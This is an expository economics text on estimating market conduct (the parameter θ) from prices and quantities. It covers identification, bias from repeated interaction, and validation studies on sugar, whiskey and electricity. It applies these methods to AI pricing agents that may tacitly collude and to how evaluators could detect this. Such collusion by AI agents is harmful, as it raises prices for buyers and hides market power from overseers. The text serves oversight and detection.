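Every index in the previous section depends on the sellers' marginal cost, either directly or through a benchmark. An outsider who sees only prices and quantities may not know whether a price is high because the sellers are holding it above cost or because their costs are high. Economists say that data identify a parameter when only one value of the parameter fits the data, however many observations there are. In 1982 Bresnahan showed why data can fail to identify θ even in a very simple market and what kind of change in demand solves the problem.

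### Two industries with the same data

If demand in the example market can shift, inverse demand becomes P = 100 + Y − Q, where Y stands for anything that changes what buyers will pay, such as their income.

Suppose the sellers are perfect competitors with a marginal cost of 10 + Q. Price equals marginal cost, which gives Q = 45 + Y/2. Now suppose the sellers form a cartel with a constant marginal cost of 10. The cartel sets its marginal revenue, 100 + Y − 2Q, equal to 10, which also gives Q = 45 + Y/2. In both cases the price is 55 + Y/2.

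When Y is zero, both industries sell 45 units at a price of 55, but the competitors make nothing on the last unit and the cartel makes 45. An outsider who sees only prices and quantities can't tell the two industries apart, and neither further changes in Y nor changes in cost will help. If a tax adds 10 to marginal cost, for example, both industries cut output to 40 and raise the price to 60.

The equation for θ shows why. If marginal cost is 10 + bQ, then P = 10 + (b + θ)Q. Shifts in Y reveal the slope of this line, b + θ, which is 1 here, but not how much of it comes from rising costs and how much from conduct. Two Cournot sellers, each with a marginal cost of 10 plus its own output, have b = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, so they fit the data as well as the cartel does. Economists call such models observationally equivalent.

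If marginal cost doesn't vary with output, an outsider can set b to zero and calculate θ from the slope. Constant marginal cost may be a reasonable assumption for some digital goods, but the outsider cannot observe cost to check it.

### Rotating demand

Bresnahan's solution also requires a change in demand that alters its slope as well as its height. For example, if the market starts at a price of 55 and an output of 45, and demand becomes twice as steep while still passing through that point, the new inverse demand is P = 145 − 2Q.

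Competitors keep producing 45 units, because at that output their marginal cost and the price are both still 55. The cartel cuts output to 33.75 and charges 77.50, because buyers are now less sensitive to price and its marginal revenue is 145 − 4Q.

| Sellers | Marginal cost | Price at the start | Price if Y rises by 20 | Price if costs rise by 10 | Price after the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
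| Competitors (θ = 0) | 10 + Q | 55 | 65 | 60 | 55 |
| Two Cournot sellers (θ = 0.5) | 10 + Q/2 | 55 | 65 | 60 | 67.86 |
| Cartel (θ = 1) | 10 | 55 | 65 | 60 | 77.50 |

The rotation doesn't have to pass through the old equilibrium. If demand is P = 100 + Y − ZQ, where Z is its steepness, the pricing equation becomes P = 10 + bQ + θZQ. Shifts in Y trace out a line with slope b + θ when Z is 1 and b + 2θ when Z is 2, so the difference between the slopes is θ. Bresnahan suggests that the price of a substitute might rotate demand in practice, since it affects how readily buyers switch away.

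In real data, a strike that the outsider doesn't know about can raise costs, which raises the price and lowers output at the same time. An outsider who only compared prices with quantities could mistake the effect of the strike for the effect of conduct. To separate the two, the outsider can use an instrument, a variable that moves one side of the market and is unrelated to the unobserved shocks on the other. Both Q and ZQ respond to the strike, so the outsider needs two instruments, and can use Y and Z.

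### Which changes in demand are enough

The argument so far assumes that the curves are straight lines. Lau (1982), in *On identifying the degree of competitiveness from industry price and output data*, gives a condition for curves of any shape. In his theorem, data on prices, quantities and shifters fail to identify θ exactly when inverse demand is separable, meaning that all the demand shifters act through a single index r(X). The value of r then determines the demand curve, regardless of whether income or the price of a substitute moved it. Lau allowed one exception, in which a demand shifter changes the price but not the sellers' output if θ has its true value.

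In their 2026 article, Matsumura and Otani argue that separability is the wrong test. Their theorem has θ and marginal cost unidentified exactly when inverse demand takes the form

P = Q^α r(X) + s(Q), with α ≠ −1/θ,

where s(Q) is any smooth function of output. If α is 0, the shifters move the whole curve up or down by the same amount, as Y does. If α is 1, they change its slope and leave its intercept alone. The excluded value of α is Lau's exception.

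Suppose that only the slope of demand changes because the example market gains customers who are just like the existing ones. Inverse demand is P = 100 − ZQ, and Z falls from 1 to 0.5 when the number of buyers doubles. Competitors with a constant marginal cost of 55 keep the price at 55 and sell 90 units instead of 45. A cartel with a constant marginal cost of 10 would choose the same price and quantities. An outsider can therefore observe years of this kind of growth without learning anything about conduct, even if they know that marginal cost is constant.

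Matsumura and Otani start their proof by supposing that two different pairs of θ and marginal cost fit the same data, and work out how the two cost functions must differ. In general, the second cost function would have to change whenever demand does. In the example, keeping the cartel at 45 units when demand rotates to P = 145 − 2Q would require its marginal cost to fall from 10 to −35, although nothing has happened to its costs. Matsumura and Otani assume that demand shifters don't affect costs, which rules out such a cost function. They then solve for the demand functions under which the second cost function wouldn't have to change with demand, and arrive at the form above.

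They also assume that the outsider already knows the demand function and that there are no random shocks, so the same values of the shifters always produce the same price and quantity. The theorem therefore concerns what perfect data could reveal, and estimating conduct from imperfect data is an additional problem.

However, the new condition does not appear to guarantee that the data identify θ. Suppose every buyer's willingness to pay changes in the same proportion, so that P = r(100 − Q). Slope and intercept change together, so by Matsumura and Otani's condition the data should identify θ. A cartel with a marginal cost of 10 sells 45 units at 55 when r is 1, and 47.5 units at 105 when r is 2. Competitors whose marginal cost is 10(100 − Q)/(100 − 2Q), which rises with output, sell the same quantity at the same price as the cartel for every value of r. The two industries still match if the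 10 is replaced with any other cost level in both. The proof fails here because it varies the demand shifter while holding output and cost fixed, which cannot happen in equilibrium in this market because output and cost together determine r.

Lau's condition classifies this case correctly but fails in another. If a single shifter rotates demand around the competitors' equilibrium, demand is separable, yet the rotation would change a cartel's price and quantity but not the competitors'. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by finding or creating separate changes in the intercept and the slope, like Y and Z above. Both conditions then imply that the data identify θ. Genesove and Mullin's study of the sugar industry relied on summer canning, which shifted demand for sugar non-proportionally.

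### How much data it takes

Data can identify θ in principle and still yield poor estimates. Perloff and Shen (2001) argued in *Collinearity in Linear Structural Models of Market Power* that this always happens when demand and marginal cost are both linear. By their count, more than a hundred studies had used Bresnahan's general approach, many of them in the linear form.

Their objection is about separating the effects of Q and ZQ, as the outsider has to do. In the growing market above, ZQ stays at 45 however many buyers there are, so no statistical method can measure its effect. Perloff and Shen offered a proof that, without random shocks, the variables in the pricing equation are always perfectly collinear, meaning that one is an exact combination of the others. They also simulated markets with a true θ of 0.5. Their average estimates using two-stage least squares, a standard method, ranged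 from −1.53 to 0.09.

Matsumura and Otani (2023), in *Resolving the Conflict on Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, found the mistake in the proof. The combination of variables it constructs includes Y, which affects demand but does not appear in the pricing equation. If Y varies, the variables in that equation need not be collinear. Perloff and Shen had set the effect of Y to zero in their simulations, so the slope of demand changed but its intercept did not, and the data could not identify θ.

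The estimates confirm this. In the simulated market, any value of θ fits perfectly if the assumed effect of each cost variable is (1 + θ)/1.5 times its true size and the constant is adjusted to match. When Matsumura and Otani repeated the simulation with 50 observations and almost no noise, the average θ was −0.241 and the average estimated effect of a cost variable was 0.506, compared with a true value of 1. Because (1 − 0.241)/1.5 is 0.506, these averages fit the data as well as the true values do. The estimates were no better with 1,000 observations, where the average θ was −0.177.

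Restoring Y solved the problem, given enough data. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in θ, whose true value is again 0.5.

| Standard deviation of the shocks | 50 observations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 234 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 0.25 |

The average price in these simulations is about 6, so the shocks in the second row are very large. Perloff and Shen's practical warning still partly holds. With 50 observations and moderate shocks, an estimate of 0.5 for two sellers could easily come from perfect competitors or a cartel. Agents that reprice every hour generate a thousand observations in six weeks, but the simulations draw new demand and cost conditions for each observation. A thousand hours in which demand hardly changes would be far less informative.

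θ is also hard to estimate when demand is curved. Many studies make the logarithm of price depend on the logarithm of quantity, and some have reported negative values of θ. In Matsumura and Otani (2024), *Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets with Equilibrium Existence and Uniqueness*, simulated estimates in this form were off by tens of thousands, even with 1,500 observations and a suitable rotation. The search for the best fit had reached values for which no equilibrium exists. For example, if θ divided by the elasticity of demand is 1 or more, the implied margin is at least the whole price, so marginal cost would have to be zero or negative.

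Their remedy is to forbid such values, require θ to lie between 0 and 1, and require demand to slope down and marginal cost to slope up. The typical error then falls to 0.33, which is still higher than the 0.29 expected from picking a number between 0 and 1 at random. A variant of the method reached 0.22. An estimate inside the permitted range can evidently be little better than a guess, although the simulated shocks were severe, with a typical one multiplying or dividing the price by 2.7.

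### Conduct has to stay constant

All of these methods assume that θ stays constant while demand and costs change. In *Testable implications for the Bresnahan-Lau model of market competition*, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2010) worked out what the data must look like if θ is constant, without assuming any particular shape for demand or cost.

A rise in wages or raw-material prices moves the market along the demand curve. The first requirement is therefore that every cost shifter produce the same ratio of price change to quantity change at a given point on the curve. That ratio is the slope of demand, and it cannot be positive.

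The second requirement concerns θ. Find two demand conditions under which the sellers face the same costs and choose the same output. Their marginal cost must then be the same in both, so any difference in price comes from the slope of demand:

θ = −(change in price)/(Q × change in P′(Q)).

Suppose that the sellers in the example market produce 45 units at a price of 55 when the slope is −1. When the slope is −2 and Y has moved so that they again produce 45, they charge 100. The price has risen by 45 and the slope has changed by −1, so θ is 45/45, or 1. If the slope then moves to −3 and output is still 45, a cartel would charge 145. If the sellers charge only 120, comparing the prices at slopes −2 and −3 gives a θ of 20/45, or 0.44, and no constant θ fits all three observations.

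This test needs at least two demand shifters that move independently. With only one, the restriction on θ rules nothing out. Suppose that two agents with a marginal cost of 10 price like a cartel when Y is 0 and like Cournot sellers when Y is 30. Output rises from 45 to 80 and the price falls from 55 to 50. An outsider who assumes constant conduct could explain this by perfect competition and modest economies of scale, with marginal cost falling from 55 to 50, and so miss the agents' change of behaviour.

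Conduct can also appear to change when no seller has changed its behaviour. The OFT review by RBB Economics points out that the market's θ depends on each seller's parameter and market share. If a cooperative agent loses customers to an aggressive one, the market's θ falls even though neither agent has changed its strategy. An evaluator therefore needs to check market shares as well as prices before attributing a change in θ to a change in strategy.

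### Different products need many parameters

So far the sellers offer the same product, and a single θ describes the market. When products differ, each has its own price, and a seller may hold back for the sake of one rival but not another. With two products, the price of the first satisfies

q₁ + (p₁ − c₁)(∂q₁/∂p₁) + κ₁₂(p₂ − c₂)(∂q₂/∂p₁) = 0.

Here p, q and c are each product's price, quantity sold and marginal cost. The first two terms are the effect of a rise in p₁ on the first seller's own profit. The third is the effect on the rival's profit, multiplied by κ₁₂, the weight the first seller gives to that profit.

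With J products there are J(J − 1) such weights, which means 20 for five products and 380 for twenty. Each pricing equation contains J − 1 of them. To separate them, an outsider needs at least J − 1 variables that change how customers move between particular pairs of products without changing costs. Nevo (1998), in *Identification of the oligopoly solution concept in a differentiated-products industry*, concluded that such requirements are hard to meet in practice.

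Nevo discusses a menu approach instead. The analyst lists a few specific models, such as independent pricing and full collusion, and asks which fits the data best. This approach also needs suitable instruments, and Berry and Haile later gave general conditions for them.

Another option is to assume that every seller gives every rival the same weight. This leaves one number to estimate, but it can hide coordination among only some of the sellers, which is what an evaluator most wants to find. If two agents out of five coordinate and the other three compete, a common weight averages the pair's behaviour with everyone else's.

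The problem remains even when costs are known. In a simulation with five agents, the evaluator knows every term except the weights, but one set of prices gives only five equations for 20 unknown weights. The evaluator would need at least four sets of prices, from suitably different demand conditions, and the weights would have to stay constant across them.

### Simulated and deployed agents

In a simulation, the evaluator knows demand and costs, and so can calculate a single θ without estimating it statistically. A simulation is still a good place to test a statistical method, because the evaluator can hide the costs, estimate θ from prices and quantities, and compare the estimate with the true value.

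Once the agents price real goods, both explanations of a high price are possible again. There is also little data to analyse yet for language models because, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, their use in pricing was too recent to have produced public data at scale. Suitable changes in demand may take a long time to occur, but an evaluator who can influence demand or costs can create the changes needed.

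Bergquist and Dinerstein (2020), in *Competition and Entry in Agricultural Markets*, lowered the marginal cost of human traders in Kenyan maize markets by a known amount. For a month, they paid all traders in randomly chosen markets a subsidy on every kilogram sold. The traders passed only 22 per cent of the saving on to customers.

That figure alone doesn't reveal conduct. If marginal cost is constant, sellers pass on a share of a cost change equal to

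1/(1 + θ(1 + E)),

where E = QP″(Q)/P′(Q) measures how demand curves and is zero for a straight line. With straight-line demand, even a cartel would pass on half. A pass-through of 22 per cent requires an E of about 2.5 if the traders collude. If three traders, the median number in a market, compete as in Cournot's model, it requires an E of about 9.6. So the researchers ran a second experiment, in which they offered customers random discounts and recorded how much they bought. This gave them the shape of demand without any assumption about the traders.

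The combined results fitted joint profit maximisation and ruled out Cournot competition with 95 per cent confidence. Bergquist and Dinerstein reached the same conclusion with a more general model that lets marginal cost vary with output. Only 30 per cent of the traders had reported an explicit price agreement, and most claimed to compete hard on price. Similar experiments could test a language model's account of its own pricing.

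A marketplace that hosts pricing agents could go further and rotate demand. Suppose the operator of the example market refunds half of the price to buyers and charges them a fixed fee of 27.50 per unit. At a price of 55, a buyer still pays 55 in total, so sales are still 45. But when an agent raises its price by 1, the buyer pays only 0.50 more. The agents therefore face the steeper demand curve P = 145 − 2Q, and the expected prices are in the last column of the earlier table.

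Neither the fee nor the refund would be enough alone. The fee only moves the intercept, as Y does. The refund doubles what buyers will pay at every quantity, and a cartel and competitors with rising costs can respond to that proportional change in the same way. If the agents do behave like a cartel, the experiment also costs buyers money, because the price rises to 77.50 and they pay 66.25 after the refund and the fee. A smaller rotation would do less harm, but the operator would need more data to detect the response.

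Agents that are still learning can look like perfect competitors. After the rotation, Q-learners may need many rounds to discover that higher prices have become more profitable, and until they do, they go on charging 55 and selling 45 units, as competitors would. The operator can check for this with a flat voucher of 20 per unit, which should raise the price to 65 whatever the agents' conduct. If the price responds to the voucher but not the rotation, competition is a good explanation. If it responds to neither, the agents haven't adapted, and the experiment has to run longer. Even agents that have adapted may sustain their prices through threats over many rounds, and a one-round equation can then give a biased θ however well the operator designs the rotation.

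## Why repeated interaction biases the estimate

Bresnahan's method infers conduct from how price and output move when demand changes. If sellers follow the one-round pricing equation, these movements show how far price is above cost. Sellers who meet repeatedly may price by another rule, and the method can then be badly wrong even with unlimited data and perfect instruments. Corts (1999), in *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power*, made this argument with algebra and simulations. RBB Economics call it "a serious stumbling block" for anyone who uses θ to tell collusion from competition.

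### A price that never moves

Suppose the two agents in the example market hold their price at 46 whatever happens to demand. Their marginal cost is 10, but an outsider knows only that it is constant. When inverse demand rises from P = 100 − Q to P = 110 − Q, sales rise from 54 to 64.

The slope of demand is −1, so the outsider fits the equation P = MC + θQ. Output has risen by 10 and the price hasn't changed, so the outsider estimates θ as 0, the value for perfect competition, and marginal cost as 46. The agents' actual margin is 36, and their as-if θ is 36/54, or 0.67, before the boom and 36/64, or 0.56, during it. Rotating demand doesn't help, because the price still stays at 46.

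If the agents instead cut their price to 44 in the boom, they sell 66 units. Price has fallen by 2 while output has risen by 12, so the estimated θ is about −0.17 and the estimated marginal cost is 55, which is more than the agents charge. The outsider can at least tell from such a result that the model is wrong, which would not be apparent from an estimate of 0.

RBB Economics describe a 2010 study of Brazilian cement by Salvo, who argued that the threat of imports capped the domestic price, although imports made up only 1 to 2 per cent of consumption. A capped price cannot respond to demand, and the standard method gave a θ close to 0. The estimate stayed close to 0 even after Salvo allowed for the cap. RBB Economics suggest that the producers may have been colluding at less than the monopoly price, which would introduce the bias Corts identified.

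### The margin's level and its response

Kim and Knittel set out the problem in two formulas. They write X for the variable that shifts demand and C′ for marginal cost. The as-if conduct parameter depends on the level of the margin:

θ = −(1/P′(Q)) × [(P − C′)/X] / [Q/X].

The estimator depends on how the margin responds to X:

θ̂ = −(1/P′(Q)) × [∂(P − C′)/∂X] / [∂Q/∂X].

X cancels out of the first formula, but keeping it there makes the two easy to compare. They agree when

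[∂(P − C′)/∂X] / [∂Q/∂X] = [(P − C′)/X] / [Q/X].

The change in the margin for each extra unit sold must therefore equal the margin divided by total sales. For the agents who stay at 46, the change per extra unit is 0/10, but the margin divided by total sales is 36/54.

If demand has a slope of −1, the as-if θ is the slope of the line from the origin to the market's position on a graph of the margin against output. The estimated θ is the slope of the path the market follows when demand changes. The two slopes are equal if the path is a straight line through the origin, as it is for sellers who follow the one-round equation with a constant θ. For example, two Cournot sellers respond to the boom by raising output from 60 to 66.67 and price from 40 to 43.33. The change in price divided by the change in output is 3.33/6.67, which gives the correct θ of 0.5.

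Kim and Knittel's first proposition is that the estimator is unbiased in such a one-round setting. Their second concerns repeated games, where colluding sellers also face an incentive constraint, the condition that none of them gains by deviating from the collusive price. This adds a term I to the pricing equation:

P + θQP′(Q) − C′ − I = 0.

The agents charging 46 can be treated as a cartel (θ = 1) that prices below the monopoly level. I is 36 − 54 = −18 before the boom and 36 − 64 = −28 during it. Before the boom, I is −0.33 per unit of output, which lowers the as-if θ from 1 to 0.67. But I changes by −1 for each extra unit sold, which lowers the estimate from 1 to 0. The estimate matches the as-if θ only if I per unit of output equals the change in I per extra unit. This happens when sellers are so patient that the constraint never binds, so I is always zero and they charge the monopoly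 price.

### Price cuts in booms

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, explained why it can make sense for a cartel to cut its price when demand is strong. A seller gains more by undercutting when there are more customers to win. If the boom is temporary, the punishment comes after demand has returned to normal, so it costs the seller no more than usual. The colluders therefore have to accept a lower profit in the boom to keep one another from cheating.

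The example market gives an extreme case. Suppose the two agents set prices, and chance decides whether demand in each round is P = 100 − Q (a slump) or P = 110 − Q (a boom). An agent that undercuts the other takes the whole market for that round, but both then charge 10 in every later round. The agents value each round's profit half as much as the previous round's.

An agent that undercuts gains half of today's joint profit and loses half of the joint profit in every later round. Each round is worth half as much as the one before it, so the later rounds have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Undercutting is therefore profitable whenever today's joint profit is higher than the weighted average expected in later rounds. To prevent undercutting, the agents must earn the same joint profit in every round.

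In a slump, the agents can earn at most 2,025, by charging 55. In a boom they could earn 2,500 by charging 60, but they have to limit themselves to 2,025, which means charging about 38. An outsider who sees the price fall from 55 to 38 as sales rise from 45 to 72 would estimate θ at −0.63, although the true values are 1 in the slump and 0.39 in the boom.

This result depends on the agents' patience. If booms and slumps are equally likely and the agents value the next round's profit at 53 per cent of today's rather than 50 per cent, they can charge the monopoly price in both, and the bias disappears. Rotemberg and Saloner nevertheless found their theory consistent with the behaviour of American railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, and with movements in cement prices.

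### The size of the bias

Corts simulated two sellers who choose quantities and respond to any cheating by producing the Cournot quantity forever. He varied the sellers' patience and the persistence of demand shocks, and compared the estimated θ with the as-if θ. RBB Economics report that, on the market-level scale, an estimate of 0.60, a little above Cournot, corresponds to an as-if θ of about 0.65 if shocks are very persistent (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1). If persistence is 0.5, the same estimate corresponds to an as-if θ of about 0.95, which is nearly full monopoly pricing.

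Persistence matters because it determines how much a cheater stands to lose. In the example market, two quantity-setting agents that each produce 27 units, at a price of 46, earn 972 apiece. An agent that cheated would do best to produce 31.5 units, earning 992.25, so the punishment must cost it at least 20.25 in future profit to deter cheating. A punishment of exactly this size lets each agent produce 3 units less than its Cournot output, whatever today's demand is.

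If a boom lasts for only one round, future profits and the punishment stay the same. Each agent still holds back 3 units, so the price responds as it would between Cournot sellers, and the estimate is 0.50. If the boom is permanent, future profits grow and the punishment rises to 25. Each agent can then hold back 3.33 units, and the estimate is correct. If a slump usually follows a boom, the agents have less to lose. If the punishment shrinks to 12.25, each agent holds back only 2.33 units and the estimate is 0.25.

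The table compares these cases with the two earlier ones. In every row, the market starts at a price of 46 and an as-if θ of 0.67.

| Agents' response to the boom | Price | Output | As-if θ in the boom | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back more (permanent boom) | 50 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Hold back the same amount (one-round boom) | 49.33 | 60.67 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Hold back less (slump to follow) | 48 | 62 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
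| Keep the price at 46 | 46 | 64 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Cut the price to 44 | 44 | 66 | 0.52 | −0.17 |

When Corts modeled a market in which low demand tended to follow high demand, as it does after seasonal peaks, the estimate fell as the sellers' true market power rose. As prices approached the monopoly level, the market appeared to become more competitive than Cournot.

RBB Economics object that the estimates in these simulations are accurate once sellers value the next period's profit at more than about 55 per cent of today's. Less patient sellers would be discounting at an interest rate of at least 81 per cent per period, which is implausible for weekly, monthly or even annual data.

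The objection is weaker when there are more sellers, because each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting. In the price-setting example above, ten agents could charge the monopoly price in booms only if they valued the next round's profit at about 91 per cent of this round's, equivalent to an interest rate of 10 per cent per round. It also applies only to bias from a binding incentive constraint. Agents that keep their price at 46 out of habit produce an estimate of 0 no matter how patient they are.

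### Repairs that use data on each seller

Puller (2009), in *Estimation of competitive conduct when firms are efficiently colluding*, proposed a way to remove the incentive term. He assumes that sellers maximise their joint profit subject to the incentive constraint. If seller i has marginal cost cᵢ, its price then satisfies

P − cᵢ = −NqᵢP′(Q) + Iₜ.

The incentive term in period t, Iₜ, is zero when the constraint is slack and negative when it binds, because the sellers must then produce more than the monopoly quantity to make cheating less tempting. Puller replaces N with a parameter that is 0 under perfect competition, 1 under Cournot and N under collusion. Dividing this parameter by N gives the market-level values of 0, 1/N and 1.

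The incentive term varies over time but is the same for all sellers in a given period. With data on each seller, a researcher can absorb the term by adding a separate constant for each period (a time fixed effect). The estimate then comes from comparing sellers within a period instead of following the market as demand rises and falls. For example, if demand has a slope of −1 and two agents' marginal costs differ by 2, the lower-cost agent produces 2 more units than the other under Cournot but only 1 more under this kind of collusion.

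The method therefore needs output data for every seller that might be colluding, and cost differences that the researcher can measure or at least relate to observable variables. This is a serious limitation in markets where several sellers use copies of the same AI model and have the same costs. Those sellers produce identical quantities, so the time effects absorb all the variation in output and leave none for estimating conduct.

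Puller derived his equation for identical sellers with equal market shares, and acknowledges that unequal costs make it harder to determine how colluders divide output. He also warns that the method may fail if sellers collude less profitably than the incentive constraint allows. Agents that stick to a habitual price may well do this.

Shcherbakov and Wakamori (2015), in *A simple way to identify the degree of collusion under proportional reduction*, assume that every colluder cuts its output by the same percentage from the Cournot level, rather than that colluders maximise joint profit. They let this percentage change over time. The agents who hold their price at 46 produce 10 per cent less than Cournot sellers before the boom and 4 per cent less during it, so the measure would fall as coordination weakened. The method also relies on cost differences between sellers, and the percentage has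 no clear meaning if the colluders divide their cuts in some other way.

Fan and Sullivan, in *Measuring Competition with a Flexible Supply Model*, start from profit weights. They derive from a repeated game that each seller behaves as if it maximised

own profit + κ × (rival's profit) − ρκ × (rival's profit if it deviated).

The last term is needed because a seller that makes cheating more attractive to its rival endangers the arrangement. Both weights can differ between pairs of sellers and change over time, but they must be the same in every market where a given pair meets, because the model assumes that cheating in one market leads to punishment in all of them. A researcher can therefore estimate the weights by comparing markets at a single date.

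In this model, one seller's κ is the reciprocal of the other's, so κ reflects which seller has more bargaining power or a tighter incentive constraint and no longer measures collusion. The other weight, ρ, falls from 1 without collusion to 0 with perfect collusion. Fan and Sullivan, who aim to recover marginal cost, advise against comparing ρ across industries.

Fan and Sullivan tested their model on simulated data from two sellers who compete in 100 markets, with an average marginal cost of 4.5. A model with constant profit weights recovered cost almost exactly when the sellers didn't collude or colluded perfectly. In an intermediate case, where the sellers valued the next period's profit at 30 per cent of today's, its typical (root-mean-square) error was 5.3, more than the average cost. The error of Fan and Sullivan's model was 0.4. This was a favourable test because the simulated sellers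 played the game that their model assumes. Their model excludes markets where sellers cannot observe one another's actions, where today's prices affect tomorrow's demand, or where punishment is anything other than a return to one-round competition.

### θ as an average

Others defend the original method by arguing that θ need only be right on average. According to RBB Economics, Bresnahan argues that the method can measure average market power under collusion if the collusion rarely breaks down. Genesove and Mullin likewise allow θ to vary, as long as its variation is unrelated to the instruments. They restate Corts's critique as the claim that θ's variation is related to the instruments in a repeated game, because sellers' ability to collude depends on current demand.

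Even when conduct varies independently of demand, the estimate is an average weighted by output. For the industry that alternates between perfect competition and perfect collusion, it is 0.33 instead of 0.5, because sales are twice as high in the competitive periods. The defence fails completely for agents that hold their price at 46, because their θ is 0.67 in one state and 0.56 in the other, and no average of these can be 0.

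### AI agents and demand shocks

AI agents can produce data like these for reasons unrelated to incentive constraints. A language model may settle on a round number, or repeat its last price, and keep it when demand shifts. A Q-learner whose table lists only past prices cannot respond to demand shifts at all, so it chooses the same price in a boom as in a slump with the same price history. An outsider who estimates θ from such short-term shifts will then get a value near 0, however high the price is.

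If the same program sets quantities, sales stay at 54 in the boom and the price rises from 46 to 56. The estimate is now 10/0, which has no finite value. The agents started from the same margin in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which variable they control.

Impatience may matter less for AI agents than for the sellers in Corts's simulations. An agent that reprices every hour faces punishment within hours, so a firm that cares about annual profit has little to gain from cheating. However, the designer of a Q-learner sets the weight it places on future rewards, and that weight need not match the firm's interest rate. Some learning algorithms punish price cuts, so their prices may also depend on old demand shocks that set off price wars.

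An evaluator can check for a rigid price by seeing whether the price changes when costs do. If demand is a straight line and marginal cost doesn't vary with output, even a cartel passes on half of a cost increase. Agents that hold their price at 46 pass on none of it, which is inconsistent with any θ between 0 and 1, so the estimate of 0 from demand shifts is clearly an artefact. The evaluator needs to know that costs changed, but not what they are.

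Corts's results also imply that, if the agents plan ahead, a marketplace operator running an experiment will get a more accurate estimate from a discount that lasts for months and is announced as lasting than from one that comes and goes. A lasting discount changes the value of future cooperation along with today's demand.

An evaluator who knows marginal cost needs none of these repairs, because the as-if θ measures the margin correctly whatever game the agents are playing. Even a rough upper limit on cost helps. If the evaluator knows only that marginal cost is below 20, the margin at a price of 46 must be above 26, so θ was above 0.48 before the boom.

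Even an evaluator who knows costs can't rely on θ to predict what the agents will do next. An evaluator who measured θ at 0.67 before the boom and assumed it would stay constant would predict a price of 50 once demand rose, but the agents would still charge 46.

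## Checks against industries with known costs

Corts showed in simulations that estimates of θ can be badly biased. To learn how accurate the method is in practice, researchers have looked for industries whose marginal cost they can work out from other records. They estimate θ without using the cost data, then calculate it directly from the known costs and compare the two.

### Sugar refining

Genesove and Mullin studied the cane sugar refineries of the US East Coast from 1890 to 1914. Eighteen firms had combined in 1887 to form the Sugar Trust, which owned 95 per cent of the industry's capacity by 1892. New refiners kept entering, and their arrival twice set off a price war.

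Sugar refining was simple enough for an outsider to calculate its cost. Raw sugar was 96 per cent pure and refiners lost a little in processing, so they needed 1.075 pounds of it to make a pound of refined sugar. Labour, fuel, packaging and other variable costs came to about 26 cents per hundred pounds, according to refiners' testimony and a government audit of their books. At the average raw price of $3.30 per hundred pounds, marginal cost was therefore about $3.81, and refined sugar sold for $4.03.

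Multiplying the margin by the elasticity of demand gives a direct θ of about 0.10. Ten equal Cournot sellers would have the same θ, but the industry averaged only six firms, and the largest had 63 per cent of the market. Genesove and Mullin think the threat of new entrants or imports kept prices down.

The indirect estimate uses the summer canning season, when fruit canners' purchases rotated the demand curve. With straight-line demand, the price at which sales would fall to zero rose by $2.09, from $5.82 to $7.91. Sellers with constant marginal cost and conduct parameter θ add θ/(1 + θ) of such an increase to their price, so a monopolist (θ = 1) would have charged about $1.05 more. At a given raw price, the refiners charged only 8 cents more, which implies a θ of 0.08/(2.09 − 0.08), or 0.04. The full statistical estimate is 0.038, with a standard error of 0.024.

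If θ had stayed at 0.10 all year, the price would have risen by about 19 cents. But the direct measure averaged 0.16 in the second quarter and only 0.08 in the third, when canning peaked. The refiners competed harder just as demand shifted, and the estimator attributed the small price rise to weak market power all year. This is the bias Corts described. Genesove and Mullin note that models like Rotemberg and Saloner's could explain the seasonal pattern, but that it might also be an artefact of treating the third quarter as the canning season.

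The estimates captured changes in conduct better than the level of conduct. During the price wars, the direct θ fell from 0.129 to almost zero. The estimated θ started much lower, at 0.046, but fell by a similar amount, 0.112. The estimated fall was more than twice its standard error only when Genesove and Mullin fixed the raw-sugar coefficient at its known value. *Validating the Conjectural Variation Method*, an earlier version of their paper, likewise reports that the method detected differences in conduct better when they required costs to be stable.

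Both measures also imply that θ fell by 0.18 as the trust's share of capacity dropped from 90 to 60 per cent. But the same calculation estimated that a pound of refined sugar took 0.82 pounds of raw sugar, which is impossible. With the correct coefficient, the estimated fall in θ was 0.12.

A war in Cuba provided another check when Cuban sugar shipments to the United States stopped in the third quarter of 1897. The raw price was 68 cents higher than a year earlier, and the refined price was 70 cents higher. Genesove and Mullin's model of perfect competition predicted that the refined price would rise by 69 to 73 cents, and their monopoly model predicted a rise of 18 to 37 cents. With the known coefficient and straight-line demand, the estimated θ of 0.038 implies a rise of about 70 cents, and the directly measured θ of 0.10 implies about 66. The estimate was closer to the actual rise, perhaps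 because it was itself based on how prices respond, but a single price change is weak evidence.

Genesove and Mullin concluded that their results "largely validated" the method, since 0.04 and 0.10 both indicate a market much closer to competition than to monopoly. Kim and Knittel stress that the direct value lies outside the estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs from about −0.01 to 0.09, but agree that the gap is small in economic terms. Still, an outsider relying on the estimate would have understated the refiners' market power by more than half. Genesove and Mullin also acknowledge that sugar was a favourable case, because its technology was simple and the price of its main input varied greatly.

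### Whiskey and electricity

Clay and Troesken (2003), in *Further Tests of Static Oligopoly Models*, repeated the exercise for American whiskey between 1882 and 1898. The direct θ was about 0.09, but the method's estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.35, so here it overstated market power. Adding cost information improved the estimates, and letting conduct differ between two historical periods improved them further.

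In *Strategic Behavior in Whiskey Distilling, 1887–1895* (2003), Clay and Troesken found that the Whiskey Trust charged unusually low prices to keep competitors out, although the strategy failed. A low θ in whiskey therefore did not mean that the sellers were weak or passive.

In *Measuring Duopoly Power in the British Electricity Spot Market*, Wolfram (1999) studied a market with two dominant suppliers and inelastic demand. Most oligopoly models predict prices far above cost in such a market. Wolfram found prices above cost but well below those predictions, and attributed this to regulation, the threat of entry and the suppliers' financial contracts. The direct θ was about 0.05 and the estimated θ was 0.01, but the estimate's standard error was so large that Wolfram could reject neither perfect competition nor the direct θ.

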